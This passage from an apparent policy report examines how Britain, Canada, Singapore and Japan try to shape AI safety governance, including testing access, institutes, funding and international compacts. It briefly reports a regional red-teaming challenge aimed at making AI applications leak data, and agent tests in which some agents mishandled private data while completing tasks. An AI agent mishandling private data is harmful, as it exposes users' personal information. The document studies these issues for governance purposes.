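The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, as the press had reported the withholding of Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, 32 days before the reversal. Butcher attributes the decision to withhold that model to the White House as well, which is plausible, but the date of the original request is not public.

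The earlier access may not have been fully restored. Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI can see again, though the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters described the change as permission for developers to share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration. Developers still had no duty to share them, and it is unclear whether US agencies kept the right to see models first.

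### More money for testing and defence

Britain responded first with plans for defence at home. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan was due to warn that AI companies must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the accompanying measures included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to AI incidents. The main legal change was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure, the likely victims of an attack, to report AI-related breaches, but would place no such duty on model developers.

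On 24 October the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The 2025 Spending Review had already allotted £240 million. The new money is for research, testing new systems and developing technical standards.

A bigger budget improves AISI's tests but does not get it earlier access to American models. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report. Washington could still insist that American agencies get access first.

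The same announcement included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million will pay for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The other £65 million is for wider surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

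HM Treasury called the credits a "vote of confidence" in British leadership, and they do suggest that the companies see Britain as a useful partner. The credits are also worth up to twice what the government itself is spending on the lab, and they come from two of the companies whose models AISI tests. Narayan said in the announcement that Britain should not rely entirely on technology built overseas, but the lab will depend on donated credits for American models.

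A further £130 million will go to two cyber defence projects, one to build AI tools that protect British networks and one to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Most of the new security money therefore pays for protection that Britain can use whatever foreign developers decide. This is close to what Leicht recommends for middle powers and is probably safer than spending on influence, though it does little to change how anyone trains a model.

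### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November, AISI's two directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

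Burnham read part of the letter aloud to the House of Commons Liaison Committee the next day and then published it. Some coverage made the letter sound more certain than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), another Reuters report, attributes to AISI the statement that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those words are Burnham's own, and the passage he quoted from the letter left open whether AI could do this at all.

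The letter shows AISI's influence on its own government more clearly than anything else from 2026. Within a day the prime minister had used its advice to justify a new position, which he called a "line in the sand". Burnham told the committee that he was also drawing on conversations with the leading companies, some of which thought governments needed to intervene. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. So the companies targeted by the British position also had some part in forming it.

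### Four principles and a Manchester Compact

Burnham set out four principles on 30 November. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, and Burnham suggested they might work inside the companies. Fourth, AI should serve good purposes such as science and medicine, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

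Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He had promised to pursue common safety standards in a speech at the UN in September, the same month Norway and Finland made their appeal there. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the companies, and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

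The four principles differ in how hard they would be to carry out. Prompt reporting of incidents should be the easiest to agree on, since Trump's task force had already asked for something similar. Independent checks inside companies would go well beyond the Bletchley Declaration. Human control is the most popular principle but the hardest to achieve. If AISI's directors are right, nobody can yet show that the available methods would keep much more capable systems under control, so a government could sign up to it in good faith without knowing how to achieve it.

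Byrne, an MP on the committee, questioned whether companies would accept the principle of transparency. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies directly and that even they were worried about the pace. His answer does not settle Byrne's point, because a company can want rules in general and still withhold a particular document.

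The timetable is another difficulty. Britain is aiming for signatures at the leaders' summit in November 2027, but Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

Agreement is far from certain even by that date. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could block the compact or reduce it to general statements.

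*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs both the United States and China on board. These are the critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Britain would need both at once, because an agreement with only one would give that country's companies a reason to complain that their rivals were free to go faster.

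One advantage of the G20 is that both countries are members. Britain got both to sign the Bletchley Declaration, but it required almost nothing of them. A compact with inspections would be much harder for Britain to negotiate, and the access dispute shows how little Britain can do if Washington refuses.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had argued in October for a different coalition, with Britain helping other middle powers work together. The two proposals are compatible, since middle powers that agree among themselves might bargain better with the larger states. If the G20 talks fail, they could also pool their testing or purchasing, but they could not make up for the missing signatures on a rule about training.

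### Whether AISI needs legal powers

The access dispute revived the argument for a British AI law. Ministers faced pressure in Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted powers to demand access to models since 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that only legislation could end AISI's dependence on goodwill, though they focus mainly on other work AISI could do.

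How much a legal right to test would have helped in September depends on the model. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain. Such a law would have covered Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models, and the companies would have had to choose between satisfying the White House and launching in Britain on time. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Developers may increasingly withhold from the open market the models that governments most want to examine.

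A legal right might also make the companies less willing to cooperate voluntarily, and the US government could treat a British demand for unreleased models as interference with American firms. But a law would give a willing company a firm reason to share a model when its own government asks it not to. It would also show foreign governments that Britain itself accepts the independent checks it is proposing abroad.

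*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. AISI keeps Britain in touch with the countries that build the most powerful systems, and it could lose some of that contact if companies came to see it as a regulator. One answer would be to give the legal powers to another body and leave AISI to do the science, but companies would know that AISI had to pass its findings to the regulator.

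Business Quarter reported on 2 December that the government had decided to seek international agreement before considering a dedicated British AI law. There is a fair case for this order, since the British market is much smaller than the EU's and an international rule could cover models that never go on sale in Britain. But it also makes a law Parliament could pass on its own depend on an agreement that Washington or Beijing could block. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and has yet to introduce them, so waiting until after the G20 could easily become another postponement.

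Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access and help build a British assurance industry of firms that check other organisations' AI systems for a fee. AISI could develop Inspect into a common standard and help set requirements for systems in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet those requirements, giving government departments and private buyers a list of approved suppliers.

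With permission from a hospital or bank, firms can examine its AI system without needing a foreign government's agreement. The work would also address an old criticism of AISI, that testing a model on its own reveals little about the products built on it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the sector already adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy, and cite a government estimate of nearly £20 billion by 2030 with the right support. That would take remarkably fast growth, so the forecast needs some caution. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and warn against overloading its technical staff.

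They also propose that AISI specialise in hard technical problems that matter internationally, including verification, which means methods for checking that a company or country is keeping an agreement about AI without having to take its word. They argue that AISI could be an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it.

Verification research would be useful for the Manchester Compact, since neither the United States nor China is likely to accept limits unless it can check that the other is complying. It is less obvious that Britain is neutral, because it is a close American ally, AISI's most important partners are American companies, and China was not part of the testing agreement at Bletchley. Chinese officials might accept a verification method that their own scientists can examine but still refuse a British inspector.

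### Signs of influence after the dispute

The strongest evidence of British influence in 2026 comes from work that did not need Washington's permission. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. In June AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations. Foreign testers kept these tools throughout the dispute and would have kept them even if it had lasted a year.

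The AI Security Institute also remained an attractive partner for other governments. It announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany in June, and Britain renewed its partnership with Canada. These agreements fit the claim that British expertise spreads from one institute to another, but they are weaker evidence than shared software because a joint statement may not change how either side works.

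AISI has also kept political support at home under three prime ministers, which is unusual for a project so closely tied to the first. The third, Burnham, told MPs that it was "a global asset" and credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. His government has increased AISI's budget and given it a role in drafting international standards.

The case that Britain has influence over AI companies is weaker than it looked in April. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's pre-deployment evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and developers have presumably fixed some of them. But AISI has this influence only while it has access to the models. When Anthropic had to choose between its British testers and the US government in September, it appears to have followed the US government, and nothing Britain has done since would oblige it to choose differently next time.

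## Canada: from early research funding to a safety institute

Canada was one of the first countries to make AI research a national goal, so it is a useful case for examining whether leading in research gives a country influence over AI rules. In its March 2017 budget, the federal government set aside C$125 million over five years for the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, usually counted as the world's first national AI strategy. CIFAR, a Toronto research organisation, ran the programme. It had backed Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks, the basis of almost all modern AI, since 2004, when the approach was unfashionable.

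CIFAR built the strategy around three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The largest share of the money, C$86.5 million or about 69 per cent, paid for research chairs. The chairs gave professors a reason to stay at Canadian universities when American technology companies were hiring them away.

Safety and ethics were a small part of the strategy. One of its four goals was to lead international thinking on the economic, ethical, legal and policy effects of AI, which CIFAR pursued mainly through workshops and policy research. The strategy did not fund tests of models for dangerous abilities, which is unsurprising because language models in 2017 could barely write a coherent paragraph. A second round of funding in 2021 promised up to C$443.8 million over ten years. About 2 per cent of this, C$8.6 million, went to work on technical standards, the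 part most likely to affect foreign rules.

The 2017 strategy worked well as research policy. Its 2026 successor, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, reports that the chairs have funded over 150 researchers. It also acknowledges that nearly 70 per cent of Canadian-led start-ups end up with their headquarters abroad. That weakens Canada's influence, because where a developer is based can affect who gets to test its models. In September 2026, Washington could hold back models from British testers on the grounds that the developers were American.

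### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada first tried to turn its scientific standing into influence through the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies. At the end of its 2018 presidency, Canada joined France in proposing an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The first Trump administration resisted, fearing that the panel would burden innovation and duplicate the OECD's work. The United States did join the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France eventually launched in June 2020 with 15 founding members. China was not one of them.

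GPAI was a looser body than the proposed panel. Ministers set its direction, while experts from universities, companies and civil society worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The OECD hosted the secretariat in Paris, Canada supported a centre of expertise in Montreal, and France supported another in Paris. The experts wrote reports and ran small pilot projects, but no member had to act on the results. Their subjects included data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it describes.

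GPAI grew to 29 members, but its work overlapped heavily with the OECD's, and many governments belonged to both. In July 2024 the members agreed to merge the two efforts under the GPAI name, with 44 participating countries. The merger made GPAI more secure, but it also turned Canada's main diplomatic creation into one programme of a large organisation in which Canada has no special position.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada cites GPAI as proof that Canada "has led the world on AI governance before". That is a fair description of 2020, but governments looked elsewhere when they became worried about frontier models in 2023. The scientific review they agreed at Bletchley was close to what Canada and France had proposed five years earlier, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, was Canadian. But Britain funded and staffed it, and Canada gained little from having had the idea first.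 Britain had better timing, since ChatGPT had made ministers pay attention, and it gave its review a narrower subject than GPAI's four groups had.

The department's other example of leadership is the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, a set of ethical principles published in 2018. The Université de Montréal led the project, so it is better evidence of Canadian academics' influence than of the government's.

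### The law that Parliament never passed

In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with heavy fines for violations. If Parliament had passed it quickly, Canada would have had a general AI law before the European Union.

The bill ran into trouble for several reasons. The government had barely consulted anyone before introducing it. The text left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so it was unclear which companies it covered and whom it would protect. The industry ministry would have enforced the law while also being responsible for helping the AI industry grow. The government had also put AIDA in the same bill as a long privacy reform, so each slowed the other down.

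ChatGPT was released five months later, and ministers had to rework a bill written with hiring or lending systems in mind. In late 2023 they proposed amendments that listed the high-impact uses, added duties for general-purpose systems and brought the text closer to the EU's draft AI Act. Despite its early start, Canada was by then borrowing from Europe.

A parliamentary committee was still studying the bill in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills. The Liberals won the election that April under Mark Carney but did not bring AIDA back. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who soon said he would put less weight on regulation and more on economic benefits. The new government's choice is a better explanation than the suspension for why Canada still has no such law. The law firm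 Baker McKenzie expects legislation on particular problems, such as deepfakes and surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices.

While AIDA was before Parliament, the government offered companies a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. The first signatories in September 2023 were mostly Canadian firms, such as Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus. The code therefore covered companies that Canada could already regulate, but not those whose models worried ministers most.

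Canada had another opportunity to shape global AI governance when it held the G7 presidency in 2025. At the Kananaskis summit in June, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity, which dealt mainly with adoption by small businesses, the use of AI in government and AI's energy needs. It created no new safety commitments for developers, whereas Japan had used its presidency two years earlier to produce a code of conduct for them.

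The choice of subject probably kept the United States involved. When G7 technology ministers met in Montreal that December, Solomon said he was "delighted" that the Americans were taking part, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. He said Canada and Europe were aligned on balancing privacy and safety with innovation. As host, Canada set the agenda and used it to avoid the question on which the members disagreed.

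### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a year after Britain's. Its funding, C$50 million over five years, came from the 2024 budget's C$2.4 billion package, which went mostly to computing power. At about C$10 million a year, the institute has less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget.

The institute's structure reflects Canada's history in research. A small office in the industry ministry runs it and handles international work. CIFAR, which had managed the 2017 strategy, gives academics grants to research questions they help choose. The National Research Council, the government's own research agency, carries out projects that ministries request, including work on cyber security. Canada mostly paid scientists who stayed in their universities, unlike Britain, which hired its testers into a single team inside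 government.

This arrangement suits long-term research and costs relatively little. It is less suited to testing a new model in the few days before its release, which takes a permanent team, secure computers and staff with security clearances.

The institute's published work in its first year consisted mainly of research projects and joint exercises with other institutes. It included no report on a named frontier model of the kind AISI published with its American counterpart. CIFAR funded two larger teams, one on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence and one on bias against speakers of different dialects. Britain removed bias from its own institute's remit in 2025. Canada also joined the coalition behind Britain's Alignment Project, so some of its safety money supports a programme that AISI leads.

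### AI for All

On 4 June 2026, Carney launched a new national strategy, *AI for All*. The first of its six pillars is "Protecting Canadians and safeguarding our democracy". The others cover skills, adoption, sovereign infrastructure, Canadian companies and international alliances.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada justifies the first pillar chiefly as a way to increase adoption, arguing that trust "is not a brake on innovation". About 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60 per cent to do so by 2034. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in an international survey that the strategy cites. British ministers made the same argument in 2023, but Canada has organised its whole strategy around it. This focus on trust leads to a broad idea of safety, because people who distrust AI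 are probably thinking about everyday products such as chatbots rather than nerve agents.

Most of the first pillar concerns harms people face in daily life. The government promises new privacy and online safety laws, protection for elections, labels for AI-generated content and a certificate for trustworthy products. It also plans to work with frontier AI companies and foreign partners against cyber and national security threats from advanced systems, but does not promise a law giving Canadian testers access to unreleased models.

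The institute is to receive C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models. By comparison, small and medium-sized companies will get an extra C$700 million in subsidised computing, and a new fund that invests in growing technology companies will get C$500 million.

These ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference in priority, because chips and company shares cost far more than researchers. The institute's share of the total is a fairer measure. The strategy's apparently new funding totals about C$2.4 billion, excluding a planned public supercomputer with no stated price, and the institute receives about 2 per cent of it. Its share of the 2024 package was the same, so by this measure protection has not gained budget priority, even though the strategy lists it as the first pillar. In Britain, AISI received 12 per cent of the AI package in the 2025 Spending Review.

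The strategy does not make entirely clear whether the two sums of C$50 million are separate. It describes the money as an investment "to expand the capabilities" of the institute, which suggests new funds, and elsewhere it usually names the earlier budget when it repeats an old commitment. However, it calls the C$700 million for computing "additional" without using that word for the institute's money, and it gives no period for the spending. The institute most likely has C$100 million in total, with about half of the money for its first five years already due by the time of the announcement. It gained no new money if the government was repeating its 2024 promise.

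The November budget still emphasized infrastructure. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) reports financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, alongside money for digital regulation and AI governance.

Canada's largest recent investment in safety went to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, rather than to the safety institute. In September 2026 the government announced C$150 million for LawZero, and Germany promised another €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). LawZero (2026) put the joint commitment at up to C$300 million. It is developing AI that is safe by design and could oversee the agents that companies deploy. Canada's contribution is three times the sum in the June strategy for the safety institute.

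Funding LawZero aims to change the technology itself, which might help even if governments do not agree on rules. It is also a riskier use of money than evaluation, which produces useful information about existing models. LawZero's research may not produce a working solution, or may produce one too late.

### Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026

In June, Nichols (2026) reported in *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* that experts and policymakers privately doubted whether the United States was acting in good faith on AI safety, and that some thought Canada could lead a coalition of middle powers.

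In mid-September Carney suggested a global body for "technology stability", similar to the Financial Stability Board, through which the large economies coordinate their financial regulators. On 18 September Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. Four days later he discussed the new body with his G7 counterparts and said it would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

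The comparison with finance is useful but makes the plan sound easier than it is. The Financial Stability Board monitors risks and makes recommendations, which its members carry out through their own regulators, but it does not inspect banks. A board that tested unreleased models would need staff, secure computers and the consent of the companies and, as Britain discovered that same month, of the US government. It would be easier to set up a board that only compared national findings, but most of its members would have few findings to compare.

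Solomon was cautious about Canada's role. Asked whether the country was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to the money for Bengio's work, which he called "very leading", according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Neither example showed Canada persuading another government. That week, Carney had also signed an appeal, launched by Norway and Finland, for control of frontier models at the United Nations.

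On 13 October, two days after news that Washington had dropped its objection to British testing, Solomon was in London to renew the AI security partnership with Britain. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- On standards, the two countries will develop compatible security standards and look for areas where they could agree common international ones.
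- On information, they will share more about AI security, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports, and exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient.
- On technical work, they will hold regular exchanges on model capabilities, risks and testing methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The second area may matter most to Canada. When AISI has early access to a model, it could use a secure route to send Canadian officials warnings that their own institute cannot produce. The route has limits, because the United States also belongs to the Five Eyes and Britain may not be free to share everything companies show it.

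The third area repeats the 2024 plan for secondments in weaker terms. More than two years later, the two governments were still "exploring" staff exchanges. The agreement also describes a division of labour in which Canada brings research and Britain brings testing. This accurately reflects what each country has paid for, and it leaves Canada dependent on Britain for evidence about the newest models.

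In November Canada joined France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed too, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Scott (2026) pointed out in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

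### What the state achieved and what its scientists achieved

Other governments have adopted little of what Canada built. Dozens of countries published AI strategies after 2017, but China and Finland did so within months, and most would probably have done so without Canada's example. Canada's safety institute came after Britain's. GPAI is the best example of a Canadian institution that other countries joined. It still exists, but the OECD has shaped its current form at least as much as Canada has.

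Canada also hasn't inspired a foreign law or produced a widely used test of frontier models. Its most promising export is a more modest tool, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments have had to complete since 2019 before using an automated decision system. This questionnaire scores the risk of the automated decision and sets safeguards to match. The government publishes it openly, so any other administration can adapt it. However, it is a norm for governments and doesn't cover how companies should train models.

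There is even less evidence that the Canadian government has changed how AI companies behave. Most signatories to the 2023 code were Canadian, and the promises in the Paris Call are too recent to judge. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes Cohere as one of a handful of frontier companies in the world, which would give Canada direct authority over part of the frontier. However, outside estimates put Cohere below California's threshold.

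Canada does much better on access to meetings. It belongs to the G7 and the Five Eyes, takes part in the institutes' joint work and can gather ministers at short notice. Eleven of its recent partnership agreements cover AI. In February 2026 it launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany to share computing, models and evaluation standards. The Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* adds a commitment to explore Norway's participation and joint work on frontier models with safety built in. These agreements show that other countries want Canada as a partner, but most of the AI safety work in them is still exploratory.

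The safety institute has outlasted the prime minister who founded it, but both he and his successor are Liberals, so it has not had to survive a change of governing party, as AISI did in 2024. AIDA did not survive even the change of prime minister.

Individual Canadian scientists have had a clearer effect on the international debate than their government. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and his Nobel Prize the following year gave his warning a larger audience. Bengio chairs the scientific report that negotiators use, and he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. That same week, Canada was one of 20 countries calling for stronger oversight of AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Governments listen to both men because of their research, and neither speaks for Canada.

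The state still deserves some of the credit, because public money supported both scientists when their field was unpopular and the 2017 strategy helped keep a research community around them. But a government cannot direct this kind of influence or take it back, and Britain could appoint Bengio to lead its review without having funded his career.

LawZero is the closest Canada has come to joining the two. Germany's €100 million commitment to a Canadian organisation is stronger evidence of influence than another joint statement would be. It probably reflects Bengio's reputation more than Ottawa's diplomacy, although the alliance between the two governments may have made the joint funding easier. If LawZero's methods work, foreign developers could choose to adopt them, but Canada has no law requiring them to.

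## Singapore and Japan: testing tools, shared research priorities and company reporting

Singapore and Japan have built most of their AI diplomacy from testing software, guides, a list of research priorities and a form for companies to fill in. These are similar to Canada's most promising export, a free questionnaire for government departments. Nobody abroad has to use them, so whether foreign companies adopt them is a fairly clean test of the argument from expertise. A foreign company that adopts one either finds it useful or thinks pleasing the government behind it is worth the effort.

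### Trust in Singapore's national strategies

Singapore's first national AI strategy, published in November 2019, was mainly a plan for using AI. The government chose five national projects, such as predicting chronic disease and planning freight routes. The project in the safety and security category aimed to speed up border checks. The strategy listed trust as one of five "enablers" supporting these projects. Earlier that year the government had issued a Model AI Governance Framework, which gave voluntary guidance on matters such as when a person should review a machine's decision.

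The second strategy came out in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. It has ten enablers, including a trusted environment and Singapore's ambition to lead international thinking on AI. Both strategies treat safety as a condition for growth rather than a headline goal. The emphasis stayed the same in 2026, when Prime Minister Lawrence Wong set up a National AI Council, which he chairs, to spread AI through industries such as manufacturing and finance.

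This focus on adoption explains why Singapore has built its tools mostly for the banks, hospitals and software firms that deploy AI, and less for the few companies that train frontier models. With about six million people, Singapore also has too small a market to get companies to follow its rules in other countries.

### AI Verify

In May 2022 Singapore's government released a pilot version of AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems. A company runs the software on its own computers, so it does not have to hand its model or data to anyone. The toolkit covers eleven principles. For fairness, explainability and robustness, the software runs technical tests, such as comparing a lending model's error rates for men and women. For the other principles, such as accountability and human oversight, staff work through a checklist and record their evidence. The company gets a report with no pass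 mark, which it can show to customers or keep to itself.

Singapore's government published the code for its AI Verify toolkit in June 2023 and created the AI Verify Foundation to look after it, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among the leading members. The toolkit's original tests suited models that sort or score things, such as credit applications, but could not handle the chatbots that were by then causing concern. A second toolkit, Project Moonshot, followed in May 2024 and tests language models with question sets and simulated attacks. It overlaps with Britain's Inspect but is aimed more at firms that build products on other companies' models.

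More than 50 companies showed interest in the AI Verify pilot, and the AI Verify Foundation's membership later grew well past 100. But joining takes little effort and is weak evidence that a company runs the tests. A 2025 pilot is better evidence. The foundation paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, which examined real products. Participation was voluntary. The published lessons are mostly about how to test an application, so it is hard to tell what the companies fixed.

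In October 2023 Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a table matching AI Verify's checks to the American framework for managing AI risk. A company that has followed one can reuse much of the work for the other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* credits this kind of compatibility for Singapore's influence. The table also shows a weakness in that account, because a small country that fits its tool to a larger country's framework is partly following that country.

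### Frameworks for generative AI and agents

Singapore updates its guidance quickly. The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, completed in May 2024, covers nine areas, from data and security to incident reporting. It proposes that developers disclose basic facts about a model's safety in a standard form, much as food companies label ingredients.

In January 2026 the government published another framework for AI agents. It advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it, and to specify who is responsible for it and when they must approve its actions. It also covers technical controls and what users need to know. The framework is voluntary, and it was published while most governments were still discussing how to define an agent.

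Southeast Asia provides the best evidence that other governments use these texts. In February 2024, ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), meeting in Singapore, adopted a regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. Its advice to companies has the same four headings as Singapore's original framework: internal governance, human involvement in decisions, management of operations, and communication with the people affected. A January 2025 supplement on generative AI follows the nine areas of Singapore's 2024 text.

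The ASEAN guide is not binding, so members can choose another model when they make law. Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by level of risk, an approach closer to the EU's. Singapore seems to have supplied the region's common vocabulary for company practice, but not the model for the region's laws.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 Singapore gathered AI researchers and officials to agree on which safety problems most need work. OECD's *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an account by the hosts, reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries took part. The document they produced, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, appeared on 8 May.

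The committee of prominent scientists that prepared the text included Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, according to MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025). Two other members came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee started from the International AI Safety Report and revised its draft in response to participants' comments. This method is good at finding topics that experts can all accept but less good at ranking them, because nobody had to give up a favourite topic to make room for another.

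The Consensus covers only general-purpose AI and divides the research into three areas:

- Risk assessment means measuring what a system can do and how much harm could follow. It includes better evaluations and ways for outsiders to audit a model without learning the developer's secrets.
- Development means building systems that are safe from the start, which requires researchers to specify what they want a system to do, train it accordingly and check the result.
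- Control covers the period after deployment, when operators need to monitor a system, notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene.

The document also identifies subjects on which rivals would gain by sharing research. A company may want to keep secret a training method that makes its model more capable, but it has less reason to hide a way of detecting a dangerous fault, because an accident at one company would damage the others too. However, many safety methods also make models more useful, so companies may be just as reluctant to share them.

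There is little sign so far that funders or governments outside Singapore have changed their plans because of the Consensus. Britain's Alignment Project pays for work on several of the same problems, but AISI was already interested in them, so the overlap doesn't show that the Consensus had any influence. The Consensus's list of problems is also so broad that a funder could use it to justify almost any technical safety project.

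Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) called the first edition of the Consensus a living document and has since published a second, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The new edition shows that the hosts have stayed committed beyond a single conference, but it is not evidence that anyone else has.

### Singapore as a bridge between American and Chinese researchers

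The Consensus is also the main evidence for the claim that Singapore can bring Americans and Chinese together on AI safety, and it supports that claim well for meetings of researchers. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the meeting, as did academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Singapore has good relations with both governments, and Chinese scientists can usually travel there more easily than to Washington.

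Singapore is a useful meeting place, but the case for calling it a bridge is weaker if a bridge has to enable contact that would not have happened otherwise. Chinese and Western scientists had been meeting since 2023 in a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and they also work together in China. For example, a University of Cambridge researcher was one of the three leaders of the World Internet Conference report on frontier AI, alongside colleagues from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

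The Consensus also came from contact between scientists, not an agreement between states, so it does not oblige either government to share test results or warn the other about an incident. It may help indirectly, because experts from both countries already accept the basic terms that negotiators would use in a joint rule on monitoring.

Singapore's institute spends more of its effort on domestic work. The government founded it in 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with S$50 million to study technologies such as those that analyse data without exposing personal details. In May 2024, the government made it the national AI safety institute.

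In 2026 the institute reported on a red-teaming challenge in which participants from 14 countries across Asia and the Pacific tried to make AI applications leak data in English and in regional languages. The applications behaved inconsistently and had inadequate protections in languages other than English. The institute and its South Korean counterpart also tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Some agents mishandled private data while completing the task correctly, so a company that measured only task success would have missed the problem.

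This is sensible work for a small institute, because American and British testers have less reason to check Thai or Malay, and a safeguard that works only in English protects a minority of the region's users. Developers seem to value the expertise. IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft worked with the Singaporean institute on evaluation in 2026, as it did with the American, Australian and British ones. Microsoft has not made public what it changed as a result.

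### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's opportunity came with its G7 presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, the leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process. By 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they had agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct. The Bletchley Declaration got more attention, but the Hiroshima code is much more specific about what developers should do.

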